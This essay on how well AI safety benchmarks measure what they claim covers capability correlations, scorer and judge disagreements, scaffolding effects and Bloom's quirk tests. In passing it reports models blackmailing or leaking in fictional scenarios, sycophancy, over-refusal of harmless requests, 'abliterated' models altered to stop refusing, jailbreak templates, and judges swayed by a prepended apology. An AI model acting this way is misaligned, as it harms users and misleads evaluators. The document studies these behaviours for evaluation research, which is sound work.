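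Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark may capture a real safety property and still correlate highly with capability. They write that such a property will probably improve as models become more capable, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere. This is sensible advice about where to focus research, but the correlation doesn't make the benchmark invalid. A hospital choosing between two models would still want to know which gives safer advice, even if the difference came entirely from medical knowledge.

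Developers may also improve capability and safety together. A well-funded developer can afford both a larger model and more safety training, so capability and safety would correlate across developers even if neither affected the other. If this were the main explanation, the correlation should be weaker among models from the same developer.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared capability with two kinds of safety in up to 41 models from 12 developers. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Capability correlated at −0.16 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and at 0.34 with resisting jailbreaks. Within the six developers that had at least four models, the correlations varied in sign and averaged −0.14 and 0.26, respectively.

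So the correlations barely shrank, though with so few models per developer this is weak evidence either way. More importantly, models with similar capability scores differed a good deal in safety on these two tests, depending on who made them. After adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in ranks on the first test and over half on the second.

A single correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, because each can produce the same value. An experiment could, for instance by testing one model before and after safety training that leaves its capability unchanged. Without such an experiment, a high correlation is a good reason to read the benchmark's items and check what a model needs to pass them, but it isn't enough to justify relabeling the benchmark as a capability test.

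### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

In September 2026, Meera Desai and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with capability tests and with one another in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks, and labelled each benchmark by what its own paper says it measures. The safety labels were refusal, over-refusal, bias, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and safety detection (recognising harmful content).

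They then dropped eight benchmarks, leaving 48. Four were saturated, and four seemed to rank models by whether their answers fitted the required format. One of these, bAbI, told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 items needed two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models failed all 52. The researchers looked for such problems by comparing their rankings with HELM's, but the two datasets shared only three models, which can easily fall in the same order by luck. Some of the remaining benchmarks may therefore have format problems too.

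Benchmarks with the same capability label agreed fairly consistently on how to rank the models. For the refusal, safety detection and bias labels, correlations between benchmarks with the same label varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. On average, the correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety.

Desai and colleagues also analyzed responses to individual items in the 37 benchmarks with pass-or-fail results. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the one-parameter item model twice, once giving each AI model a single level for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate level for each. They hid a fifth of the responses and used AUC to compare how well the two versions predicted them.

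| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate levels |
|---|---|
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

A gain of 0.032 means that, out of 100 comparisons between a pass and a failure, the version with separate levels puts about three more in the right order. This gain is modest, but nearly three times the gain for capability benchmarks. The published confidence interval is narrow (0.0319 to 0.0326) because the researchers resampled items and kept the models fixed, so it doesn't show how much the gain would change with a different pool of models.

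Refusal and over-refusal needed separate levels more than any other pair. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. The single-level version can't represent this opposition, because a higher level must raise the chance of passing on both benchmarks. The researchers reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks to get round this problem, but they don't report doing so for over-refusal. Part of the 0.062 could therefore come from a single trait, strictness, that helps on refusal tests and hurts on over-refusal tests.

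Strictness is probably not the only factor that determines both scores. If it were, and the tests were reliable, the correlation should be close to −1. A refusal score should therefore be reported with an over-refusal score.

Among the capability benchmarks, reasoning benchmarks correlated strongly with one another, but about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that they measure reasoning in particular, because a general ability to do well on tests would produce the same correlations.

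Desai and colleagues also report that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark. The average difference in the size of the correlations, ignoring their sign, was only 0.04, which is weak evidence that these benchmarks as a group measure capability.

### Format against concept

Desai and colleagues then tested for the method effects that worried Campbell and Fiske, using the benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension or refusal. For each pair, they predicted the strength of the correlation from whether the two benchmarks shared a label and whether they shared a score format. The three formats were multiple choice, free response matched to a reference answer, and free response graded by a judge model.

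The coefficient for a shared format was 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for a shared concept. When the researchers divided formats only into judge-graded and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058. This pattern resembles the invented table at the start of the section and fits the earlier finding that three factors behind eight safety benchmarks corresponded to three types of scorer.

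But judge models graded all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks, so the effect of a benchmark's format is hard to separate from the effect of the concept it tests. The one refusal benchmark they did not grade, the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, ranks models similarly to other multiple-choice tests. A large part of the second result therefore depends on this one benchmark and on the similarity between reasoning and comprehension tests.

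SG-Bench's multiple-choice items may also measure whether a model recognises safe behaviour rather than whether it behaves safely. A model could pick the safer of two options and still respond unsafely when asked to write a reply to a harmful request. A fairer test would put several refusal benchmarks and several reasoning benchmarks into both multiple-choice and written-reply formats.

The study's comparison of bias benchmarks comes closer to that design, because several have separate scores for gender and race. If gender bias were one attribute, gender scores from different benchmarks should agree. But gender and race scores from the same benchmark correlated far more strongly than gender scores from different benchmarks did, and the average correlations differed by 0.72.

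Such a large difference is hard to dismiss, but it has two possible explanations. The wording and scoring of each benchmark may affect the results more than the bias being measured does, or the benchmarks may be based on different definitions of bias. BBQ uses questions that invite stereotypes, while Discrim-Eval uses decisions about loans and scholarships. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, for both gender and race.

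Both results held in separate analyses of models released before and after October 2024. In the comparison of judge-graded benchmarks with the rest, the gap between the format and concept coefficients was larger for the newer models (0.84) than for the older ones (0.43). Regrading four of the benchmarks with a different judge model made almost no difference.

### What BBQ accuracy measures

In a typical item from BBQ, the bias test in HELM Safety, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

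Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with bias benchmarks or with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring the sign of each correlation. The average correlation was 0.15 higher for reasoning benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. For comparison, they ran the same test on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, and it clearly grouped with the other over-refusal benchmarks.

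The way the benchmark combines its questions may explain some of this. Half of the BBQ accuracy score comes from questions like the one about the gym, and half from versions in which the passage gives the answer. When Ren and colleagues analysed the halves separately, the answerable questions correlated with capability at 0.77, as expected for a reading exercise, while the unanswerable ones correlated at −0.37. Averaging the halves therefore mixes reading ability into the bias score.

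The threshold for relabelling was also low. Bias benchmarks hardly agree with one another, so a benchmark that correlates only moderately with reasoning tests can still resemble them more than it resembles other bias benchmarks. The result is good evidence that BBQ accuracy reflects reasoning, but weaker evidence that it reflects only reasoning.

Developers rely on BBQ accuracy. According to Desai and colleagues, it was the only bias benchmark, of those they studied, reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer could raise the score by improving a model's reading comprehension, and a buyer could not tell from the score whether the model had become less biased.

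### When tests agree for the wrong reason

Two tests can agree because they share a flaw. R-Judge, for example, asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, gives no direct credit for correctly labelling a record safe. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Wang and colleagues found that calling every record unsafe scores better than five of the 21 models they tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Two benchmarks with this scoring rule would both reward models that call everything unsafe, and their agreement would look like evidence that both measure safety.

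Similarly, questionnaires could agree perfectly about how models describe themselves and still give a poor picture of how the models behave. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlates models' answers on a new personality questionnaire with their answers on an established one. It also compares the answers with ratings of the models' responses to behavioural prompts, and reports a gap between the two.

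Agreement between two safety benchmarks is stronger evidence that both measure safety when they are otherwise very different, such as when one gives an agent multi-step tasks and the other asks a chatbot single questions.

### When tests disagree

Random error lowers correlations. In classical test theory, the correlation one observes is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

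If two attributes correlate at 0.80 but the tests measuring them have reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, the observed correlation will be about 0.44. Reliability falls when models score close together, as they do on many safety benchmarks, so safety tests could agree less than capability tests even if both were equally valid. Desai and colleagues dropped saturated benchmarks, which removed the worst cases, but did not correct the remaining correlations for reliability.

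Testing only a few models also adds noise to the correlations between benchmarks. Wang and colleagues first compared seven models on R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between recognising harmless records and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

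Noise doesn't explain all the disagreement, though. Scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm were each highly consistent between one half of the items and the other, yet the two benchmarks ranked the models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, but it correctly identified only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records, the worst result in the group. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may raise the score of a small model that can't finish the task.

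These two benchmarks measure different behaviours, so there was little reason to expect them to agree. The same may be true of benchmarks that share a label. Desai and colleagues make this point too, and don't take weak agreement as proof that the benchmarks are poorly built. They compare safety with the Apgar score for newborns, an index of the same kind as the socioeconomic score discussed earlier.

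Whether weak agreement counts against a benchmark therefore depends on what its builders claim it measures. If they say it measures a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, it should rank models much as other tests of that tendency do. If they say it measures only refusal of cyberattack requests in German, its ranking could differ from theirs and still be valid. But many benchmark papers describe their target only as "safety" or "bias", so readers can't tell which comparison would be fair.

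### Taking general ability out

Since general ability affects so many tests, it helps to ask whether two safety benchmarks still agree among models of equal ability. A partial correlation estimates this. If A and B are the safety benchmarks and C is a capability score, then

partial correlation of A and B = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) ÷ √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

where r_AB is the ordinary correlation between A and B, and so on. Three invented cases show what difference it can make:

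| A with B | A with C | B with C | A with B, holding C fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.56 |

In the first case, nearly all the agreement between the two safety benchmarks disappears. In the second, most of it remains, so the benchmarks share something besides general ability.

In the third case, differences in the models' ability had hidden the agreement between the benchmarks. This could happen if benchmark A used disguised harmful requests, which capable models recognise more often, while benchmark B counted failed attempts to carry out harmful requests as safe, which raises weak models' scores.

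A partial correlation near zero is ambiguous. If more capable models really are safer, holding capability fixed also removes real differences in safety, so two good safety benchmarks could correlate only weakly. A high partial correlation is more informative, as long as the capability score is good.

Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with forbidden questions from another benchmark, StrongREJECT, which they placed inside three jailbreak templates. Among 19 models, scores on the two tests correlated at 0.72 after adjusting for the capability tests MMLU and GPQA. Shared format is a less likely explanation than usual, because AgentHarm uses multi-step tasks with tools and StrongREJECT uses written answers, although OpenAI models graded both. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13. The two tests therefore seem to measure something like willingness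 to help with harm, which is narrower than safety.

The estimate is imprecise. Resampling the developers gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two further models had no usable AgentHarm result, so Wang and colleagues tried every combination of scores those two might have had. The correlation was always positive, but for some combinations the interval included zero.

Desai and colleagues do not make such a correction in their main results, but suggest it as future work. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) tried something similar on capability tests, using the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks ranging from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after removing what the models' parameter counts could predict.

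Kearns argues that the "general ability" found in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for model size. A standard factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. The thesis's preferred analysis, which controls for size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, found three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. But leaving size out of that analysis barely changed the split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the dominant factor seems to have broken up more because of the change of curve than because of the control for size.

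Model size is also a poor control for safety benchmarks. It explained only 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task, and leading developers often don't publish it. A capability score based on test results, like the one Ren and colleagues built, would work better.

To check whether safety benchmarks agree for reasons other than general capability, researchers should estimate capability from capability tests alone. Desai and colleagues suggest removing the first principal component of the correlations among all their benchmarks, but most of those are safety benchmarks, so the component could contain some of the agreement that researchers are trying to detect. Desai and colleagues have released their scores for every model and item, so others could try both methods without running the models again.

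## How much of the spread comes from the scorer and the test conditions

A gap between two models' scores can come from the models, the scorer, or the test conditions. Running one benchmark as published can't separate these causes, because it always uses the same scorer for its prompts. A crossed design can separate them by testing every combination of prompts and scorer.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran the prompts from five benchmarks (HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions) on 13 open models. They graded the replies to each benchmark's prompts with all five benchmarks' scorers, which makes 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI developers, so one might expect them to measure much the same thing.

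Four of the models were ordinary chat models, and six were popular fine-tuned models, including some with extra training in finance or medicine. The other three were "abliterated", meaning altered to stop them refusing. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded that reply, so differences in what the model wrote can't explain disagreements between scorers.

### Five scorers on the same replies

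On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the five scorers gave very different results:

| Scorer | Judge model | What it counts as unsafe | Replies called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any kind of answer | 97.4% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | At least 4 out of 5 for breaking policy | 29% |
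| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | Specific harmful details | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer gave rates near 100% on the other benchmarks' prompts too. A scorer that marks nearly every reply unsafe will put models near 100% on any benchmark, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out when they ranked the models.

Three of the scorers use the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, but their unsafe rates range from 29% to 45%. That difference must come from the instructions, the grading scale or the cut-off for "unsafe".

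Across the whole study, a model's unsafe rate typically varied more when the researchers changed only the scorer than when they changed only the prompts. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive, which seems right. Changing the scorer made more difference for only eight of the 13 models, a count that would be unremarkable on its own (p = 0.29). The reported p-value of 0.05 therefore depends on the differences being larger in those eight models than in the other five. The gap was widest for abliterated and specialised models and narrower for ordinary chat models, which most buyers compare.

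At least the extreme scorer doesn't seem to be responsible for the spread. On the StrongREJECT prompts, unsafe rates varied between scorers by only 0.107 on average. That would be impossible if the calculation included one scorer near 0.97 and another near 0.21, so it must have excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer here too.

Disagreement between scorers also depends on the prompts. Scores on HarmEval varied most from one scorer to another (0.197). Its builders kept prompts that an older toxicity filter rated as highly toxic, which selects for offensive wording rather than requests with a clearly safe or unsafe answer. Scores varied least on StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose builders chose specific requests that a text reply can fulfil.

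A scorer's results can change little from one set of prompts to another because it calls few replies unsafe, or nearly all of them, so steadiness alone is not a good reason to prefer it. JailbreakBench's scorer was the steadiest (0.056). Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict threshold, but it also calls few replies unsafe, which leaves its rates less room to vary. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer would also do well by this test, since it calls nearly everything unsafe on every set of prompts.

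### Which rankings survive

A harsh scorer can add 20 points to every model's unsafe rate without changing the gaps between models. The variation in unsafe rates therefore shows mainly that scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. The researchers ranked the models under each of the 20 remaining combinations to find out whether the order changes.

The ranking was much more stable at the ends than in the middle. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the three abliterated models were always among the four least safe. In the middle, the finance model WiroAI-Finance moved across nine places out of 13, and a medical model and another finance model each moved across six.

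Some of this reordering is unavoidable. Models in the middle tend to have similar scores, so a small change can swap them, while a model at either end of the list can move in only one direction. The ends are also stable partly because of which models were included, since almost any sensible scorer will detect a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. But in practice people often choose between similar models, and one benchmark's ranking of those models may depend heavily on its scorer.

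Khan and Hadfield-Menell also looked at ten categories of harm separately. By the multitrait-multimethod reasoning described earlier, two benchmarks' fraud scores, say, should agree more closely than one benchmark's scores for fraud and for other harms do. The table gives the average rank correlations:

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
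| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four categories pass, and three of them by less than 0.01. With 13 models, margins that small could easily be chance. Even the fraud result shows little that is specific to fraud, because a model's fraud score correlates nearly as strongly with its scores for other harms. A general willingness to comply would explain most of these high correlations, and the abliterated models, which comply with nearly everything, probably raise them further.

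Two benchmarks' privacy scores hardly agree, so whether one model appears to protect privacy better than another depends on the benchmark. The replies that scorers disagreed about help explain why. When a prompt asks how surveillance cameras could reveal private information, some scorers penalise any real explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions. Some also penalise replies that refuse but still explain the issue.

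"Privacy" may also mean different things in different benchmarks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by their labels, so they treat this part of the study as exploratory.

### The software around the model

Most safety benchmarks send a question straight to the model and grade the reply. Products often wrap the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, has it check its work or splits a task into pieces. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether scores hold up when a scaffold is added. Six leading models answered questions from four sources: BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (misconceptions), a set of sycophancy questions, and a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing the right requests). They answered directly and through three scaffolds:

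- ReAct, in which the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator.
- A critic, in which a second copy of the model reviews the answer and the first copy may revise it.
- Map-reduce, in which the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the answers.

Across about 60,000 graded responses, map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 percentage points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. ReAct and the critic each lowered it by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating scaffolds as equivalent.

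Those small averages can be misleading. The critic lowered scores on BBQ by about 7.6 points and raised them on TruthfulQA by 4.1, and the two changes largely cancelled out. Effects on individual models were larger still. These are the percentages of sycophancy questions on which five of the models didn't simply side with the user:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 |
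| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 |

Both columns use the same questions, but Opus falls 16.8 points and drops from first to third, while Llama 4 rises 18.8 points. The gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 38 points to 16, so more than half of the spread disappears when the software changes.

Map-reduce lowers safety scores by 7.3 points, but that figure doesn't measure how much less safe it makes the models. Three of the four tests are multiple-choice, and the step that splits up the question usually drops the answer options. The sub-questions therefore become open-ended, and the model sees the options again only when it combines the answers. When Gringras put the options back for 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost,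 while Llama 4 recovered nothing. Much of the apparent loss of safety on those two tests probably came from the missing options.

The question format affected scores even when every call included the full question. On matched items, models scored higher on open-ended versions than on multiple-choice ones, by 4.8 points on BBQ and 19.6 on sycophancy. The gap between the best and worst models on BBQ shrank from 6.7 points to 2.5, and the top model for sycophancy changed from GPT-5.2 to Opus. A program scores the multiple-choice answers and a judge model grades the open-ended ones, so these differences combine the effects of format and scoring, much as in the previous section's comparison of score formats.

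Even a simple scoring program can create a false difference. In a side test of commercial agent software, the program looked for a capital letter as the answer and counted the word "I" in replies such as "I can determine that...". Fixing this error cut the gap between two products on factual questions from 48 points to 15. Gringras found the error by reading the replies, after the planned statistical checks had missed it and the gap had looked plausible.

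Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and recommends that someone else repeat the study with different tools. Leaving Opus out reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points.

### Splitting the error by its source

Classical test theory puts all random error into one term, while generalizability theory divides it by source. A researcher lists the conditions that could reasonably have been different, such as the benchmark, the scaffold or the judge, and estimates how much variation each adds. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the method, stresses that the choice of what counts as an acceptable alternative is substantive, not technical.

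The tutorial also distinguishes two kinds of error. Relative error changes the order of the things being measured. Absolute error includes relative error and anything that moves all the scores together. A benchmark that is equally hard for every model adds only to absolute error. If it is harder for some models than for others, this interaction between model and benchmark adds to relative error and can change the ranking.

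If only the benchmarks could have been different, the coefficient for a ranking is

G = V(models) ÷ (V(models) + V(model × benchmark) ÷ number of benchmarks)

where V stands for variance. It runs from 0 to 1, like a reliability coefficient. Suppose the models' variance is 10 and the interaction's is 40. With four benchmarks, G is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.50. With 12 it is 0.75. Running the same four benchmarks again doesn't help, because the interaction will be the same each time.

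Gringras applied a version of this analysis, with both benchmarks and scaffolds, to the five models with complete results. The interaction between model and benchmark made up 58.8% of the random variance. This percentage is for average scores, and it seems to exclude differences in difficulty that affect all models alike. Among individual safe-or-unsafe results, the same interaction accounts for only 1.9% of the variation. Most of the variation in those results is between single responses under the same conditions.

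The overall coefficient was 0.251. Combined with the published variance for models, this implies that the models' underlying averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds adds an error of about 4.5 points. Gringras projects that using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the coefficient to 0.51.

All of these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from 0.000 to 0.879, a range that extends from useless to very good. Gringras calculated it by resampling the five models, and fewer than 4% of the resamples contain all five. Dropping the sycophancy questions raises the estimate to 0.58, while including some faulty records that Gringras had excluded lowers it to 0. Gringras concludes that the interval is too wide to justify basing deployment decisions on a single safety index, but that it doesn't prove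 reliability is zero.

A low coefficient wouldn't necessarily mean that the benchmarks are bad, either, since the four tests measure different things. The interaction counts as error for someone who wants to know which model is safer in general, but it is part of what someone wants to measure if they only care which model is less sycophantic.

The same method can show how much depends on the judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models grade 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, an industry safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall harshness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions had almost no effect on average (under 0.5% of the variance), but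 it affected some judges more than others (12.4%).

Adding more prompts can't remove this error. Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more wordings and repeating every judgement eight times would cost 120 times as much as the original setup and cut the error by only another 5%.

A judge's harshness mostly causes error in absolute scores. This matters a great deal when a model has to reach a pass mark of 95%, but it largely cancels out when comparing models that were all graded by the same judge. A judge that is harsher on some models than on others is a greater danger to a ranking.

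### Consistent judges and correct judges

People often check a judge model by running it twice, but agreement between the runs shows only that the judge repeats its verdicts when given the same instructions. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on general tasks, mostly by asking which of two replies was better. Qwen 3 8B had the highest retest reliability in the study, 0.992 on MT-Bench, but also the strongest preference for one position. It chose the reply in that position about 69% of the time, although each reply appeared equally often in both positions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose the reply in its preferred position about 62% of the time.

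Most of the 21 judges had much less position bias. A safety judge that grades one reply at a time can't have this bias, but it can be consistently wrong in other ways. Judges that do well on one task also don't reliably do well on others. For example, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers.

Norman and colleagues also warn against quoting raw agreement with people. On MT-Bench, judges with about 85% raw agreement scored only about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Chance explains only part of that drop. With three possible verdicts and a one-in-three chance of agreeing by luck, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Ties probably explain much of the rest, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties.

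The best-known weakness of safety judges is that an apology can change their verdict. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added a sentence such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of replies from several models, then asked 11 judge models which version was safer. The right answer is a tie, because the rest of the reply was unchanged, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version almost every time. Command R tended to choose the version without the apology, and Command R Plus was hardly affected.

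The effect was much smaller in a realistic test, where the judges compared replies from two different models and only one model's replies had the added apology. The apology changed a model's win rate by at most about 15 percentage points, which is still enough to reverse a close ranking. A model that habitually apologises before complying could look safer than one that complies without apologising, and repeating the test would give the same result.

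The judges in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that the judges that agreed most with people weren't reliably the ones that resisted such tricks. If most safe replies in a validation set begin with an apology, a judge can score well on that set by rating replies that apologize as safe.

Using several judges helps when their mistakes differ. The best panel in the study combined judges with opposite biases and was much less sensitive than single judges, but apologies and position still affected its judgments. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the independence of judges' errors as a separate property to test, alongside accuracy and bias.

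Judges can also make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on replies to harmful requests, many of which came from jailbreak attempts. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than chance, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample excluded the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. The judges should therefore be more accurate on an ordinary benchmark, but difficult cases like these can decide how models rank.

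### What crossing can and cannot separate

A crossed design can show whether scorers disagree about the same replies, whether that disagreement changes how the models rank, and which prompts cause the most disagreement. Repeated runs of one benchmark would not show any of this.

These studies can separate the effects only of factors the researchers varied independently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell swapped whole scorers, so in general they can't say how much of the spread is due to the judge model, the rubric, the cut-off or the examples in the judge's instructions. The three scorers that share GPT-4o-mini are a partial exception, because differences among them can't come from the judge model. Separating the rest would mean running each rubric with each judge model, which could be done on the existing replies. The study also sent every prompt straight to the model, so it doesn't test whether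 the rankings would stay the same with a scaffold. Gringras varied the scaffold but gave each one its own internal instructions, so the effect of splitting up a task can't be separated from the effect of those instructions.

Crossing also can't show which scorer is right. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, four scorers put the unsafe rate between 12% and 45%, and one put it at 97.4%. The outlier is probably wrong, but the evidence for that is its rule, which counts almost any answer as harmful, not its disagreement with the other four. To choose among those four, people would need to agree on a definition of "unsafe" and then read a sample of the replies, including some that every scorer marked safe.

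## Whether scores track known differences and predict behaviour in use

In a known-groups test, the models are already known to differ in the attribute a benchmark is meant to measure, so a gap between their scores is evidence that the benchmark is valid. When nobody knows how safe the models are, a gap can't confirm that a benchmark measures safety. Researchers can create a known difference by training or instructing a copy of a model to flatter users, then running a flattery benchmark on both the copy and the original. If the copy scores higher, the added flattery is the most likely cause, which comes close to meeting Borsboom's condition that differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores.

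The test needs two results. The score should move when the construct changes, and it should stay still when something else changes, such as the length of the replies or the model's general ability. Here are invented scores for four versions of one model on two refusal benchmarks:

| Version of the model | Benchmark R | Benchmark S |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, short replies | 90 | 90 |
| Refusal training, long replies | 88 | 60 |
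| No refusal training, short replies | 25 | 55 |
| No refusal training, long replies | 23 | 25 |

Both benchmarks separate the version with refusal training from the one without, whether replies are short or long. But longer replies lower a model's score by 30 points on benchmark S and by only two on R. If two developers' models are 30 points apart on S, the lower-scoring one may just write longer replies.

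Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure the two requirements in judge models. Invariance is how often a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that shouldn't affect it, and sensitivity is how often it changes its verdict after an edit that should. A judge can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a judge that gives every reply the same verdict has perfect invariance but no sensitivity.

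One study tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go further than the evidence, with human annotators deciding which edits mattered. The judges' invariance to edits that didn't matter was 0.945, but their sensitivity to small edits that did was only 0.319, so they missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdicts. Overclaiming isn't a safety topic, and safety judges may do better. But most checks on judges, including several in the previous section, test only whether irrelevant changes affect the verdict, so they wouldn't detect this problem.

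### Ten quirks in Bloom

Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, builds a test for whatever behaviour a researcher describes. A model analyses the description, writes scenarios, and simulates the user and any tools in conversations with the model being tested. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

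Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, validated the tool on ten quirks, such as defending the moral worth of inanimate objects. For each quirk, they told a Claude model in its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) to behave that way, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They hid the instruction from the judge and ran three sets of 50 conversations per version.

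Bloom separated the two versions on nine of the ten quirks. For defending objects, the elicitation rate rose from near 0% in the ordinary model to about 70% in the instructed one. The exception was self-promotion. According to Anthropic's announcement, the ordinary model scored about 65% and the instructed one about 57% in the setting with example conversations. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the instructed one, so there was no difference for Bloom to detect.

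That explanation is plausible, since a known-groups test depends on the groups actually differing. But researchers could use the same explanation to dismiss almost any failed test. It would be safer to decide in advance how to confirm the difference, for instance by having people rate transcripts without knowing which version produced them.

The team also labelled 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, compared with 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. With only 40 transcripts, the 0.86 could easily be off by 0.1. The transcripts also covered the whole range of scores, including extreme cases, which makes it easier to agree on an order. Gupta and colleagues add that the two leading judges probably benefited from prompts refined using those judges' mistakes.

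Agreement with people can also come from superficial features. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor given only the surface form of replies reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

The bigger limitation is that the differences tested were large. A model that follows an instruction to defend inanimate objects differs greatly from one without it. The same text described each quirk to the model and guided the scenarios, so Bloom tested for exactly the behaviour the model had been told to show. Where Claude Sonnet 4 was already known to have a quirk, the team used Sonnet 3.7 instead. This makes sense for a first test, but it favours large gaps.

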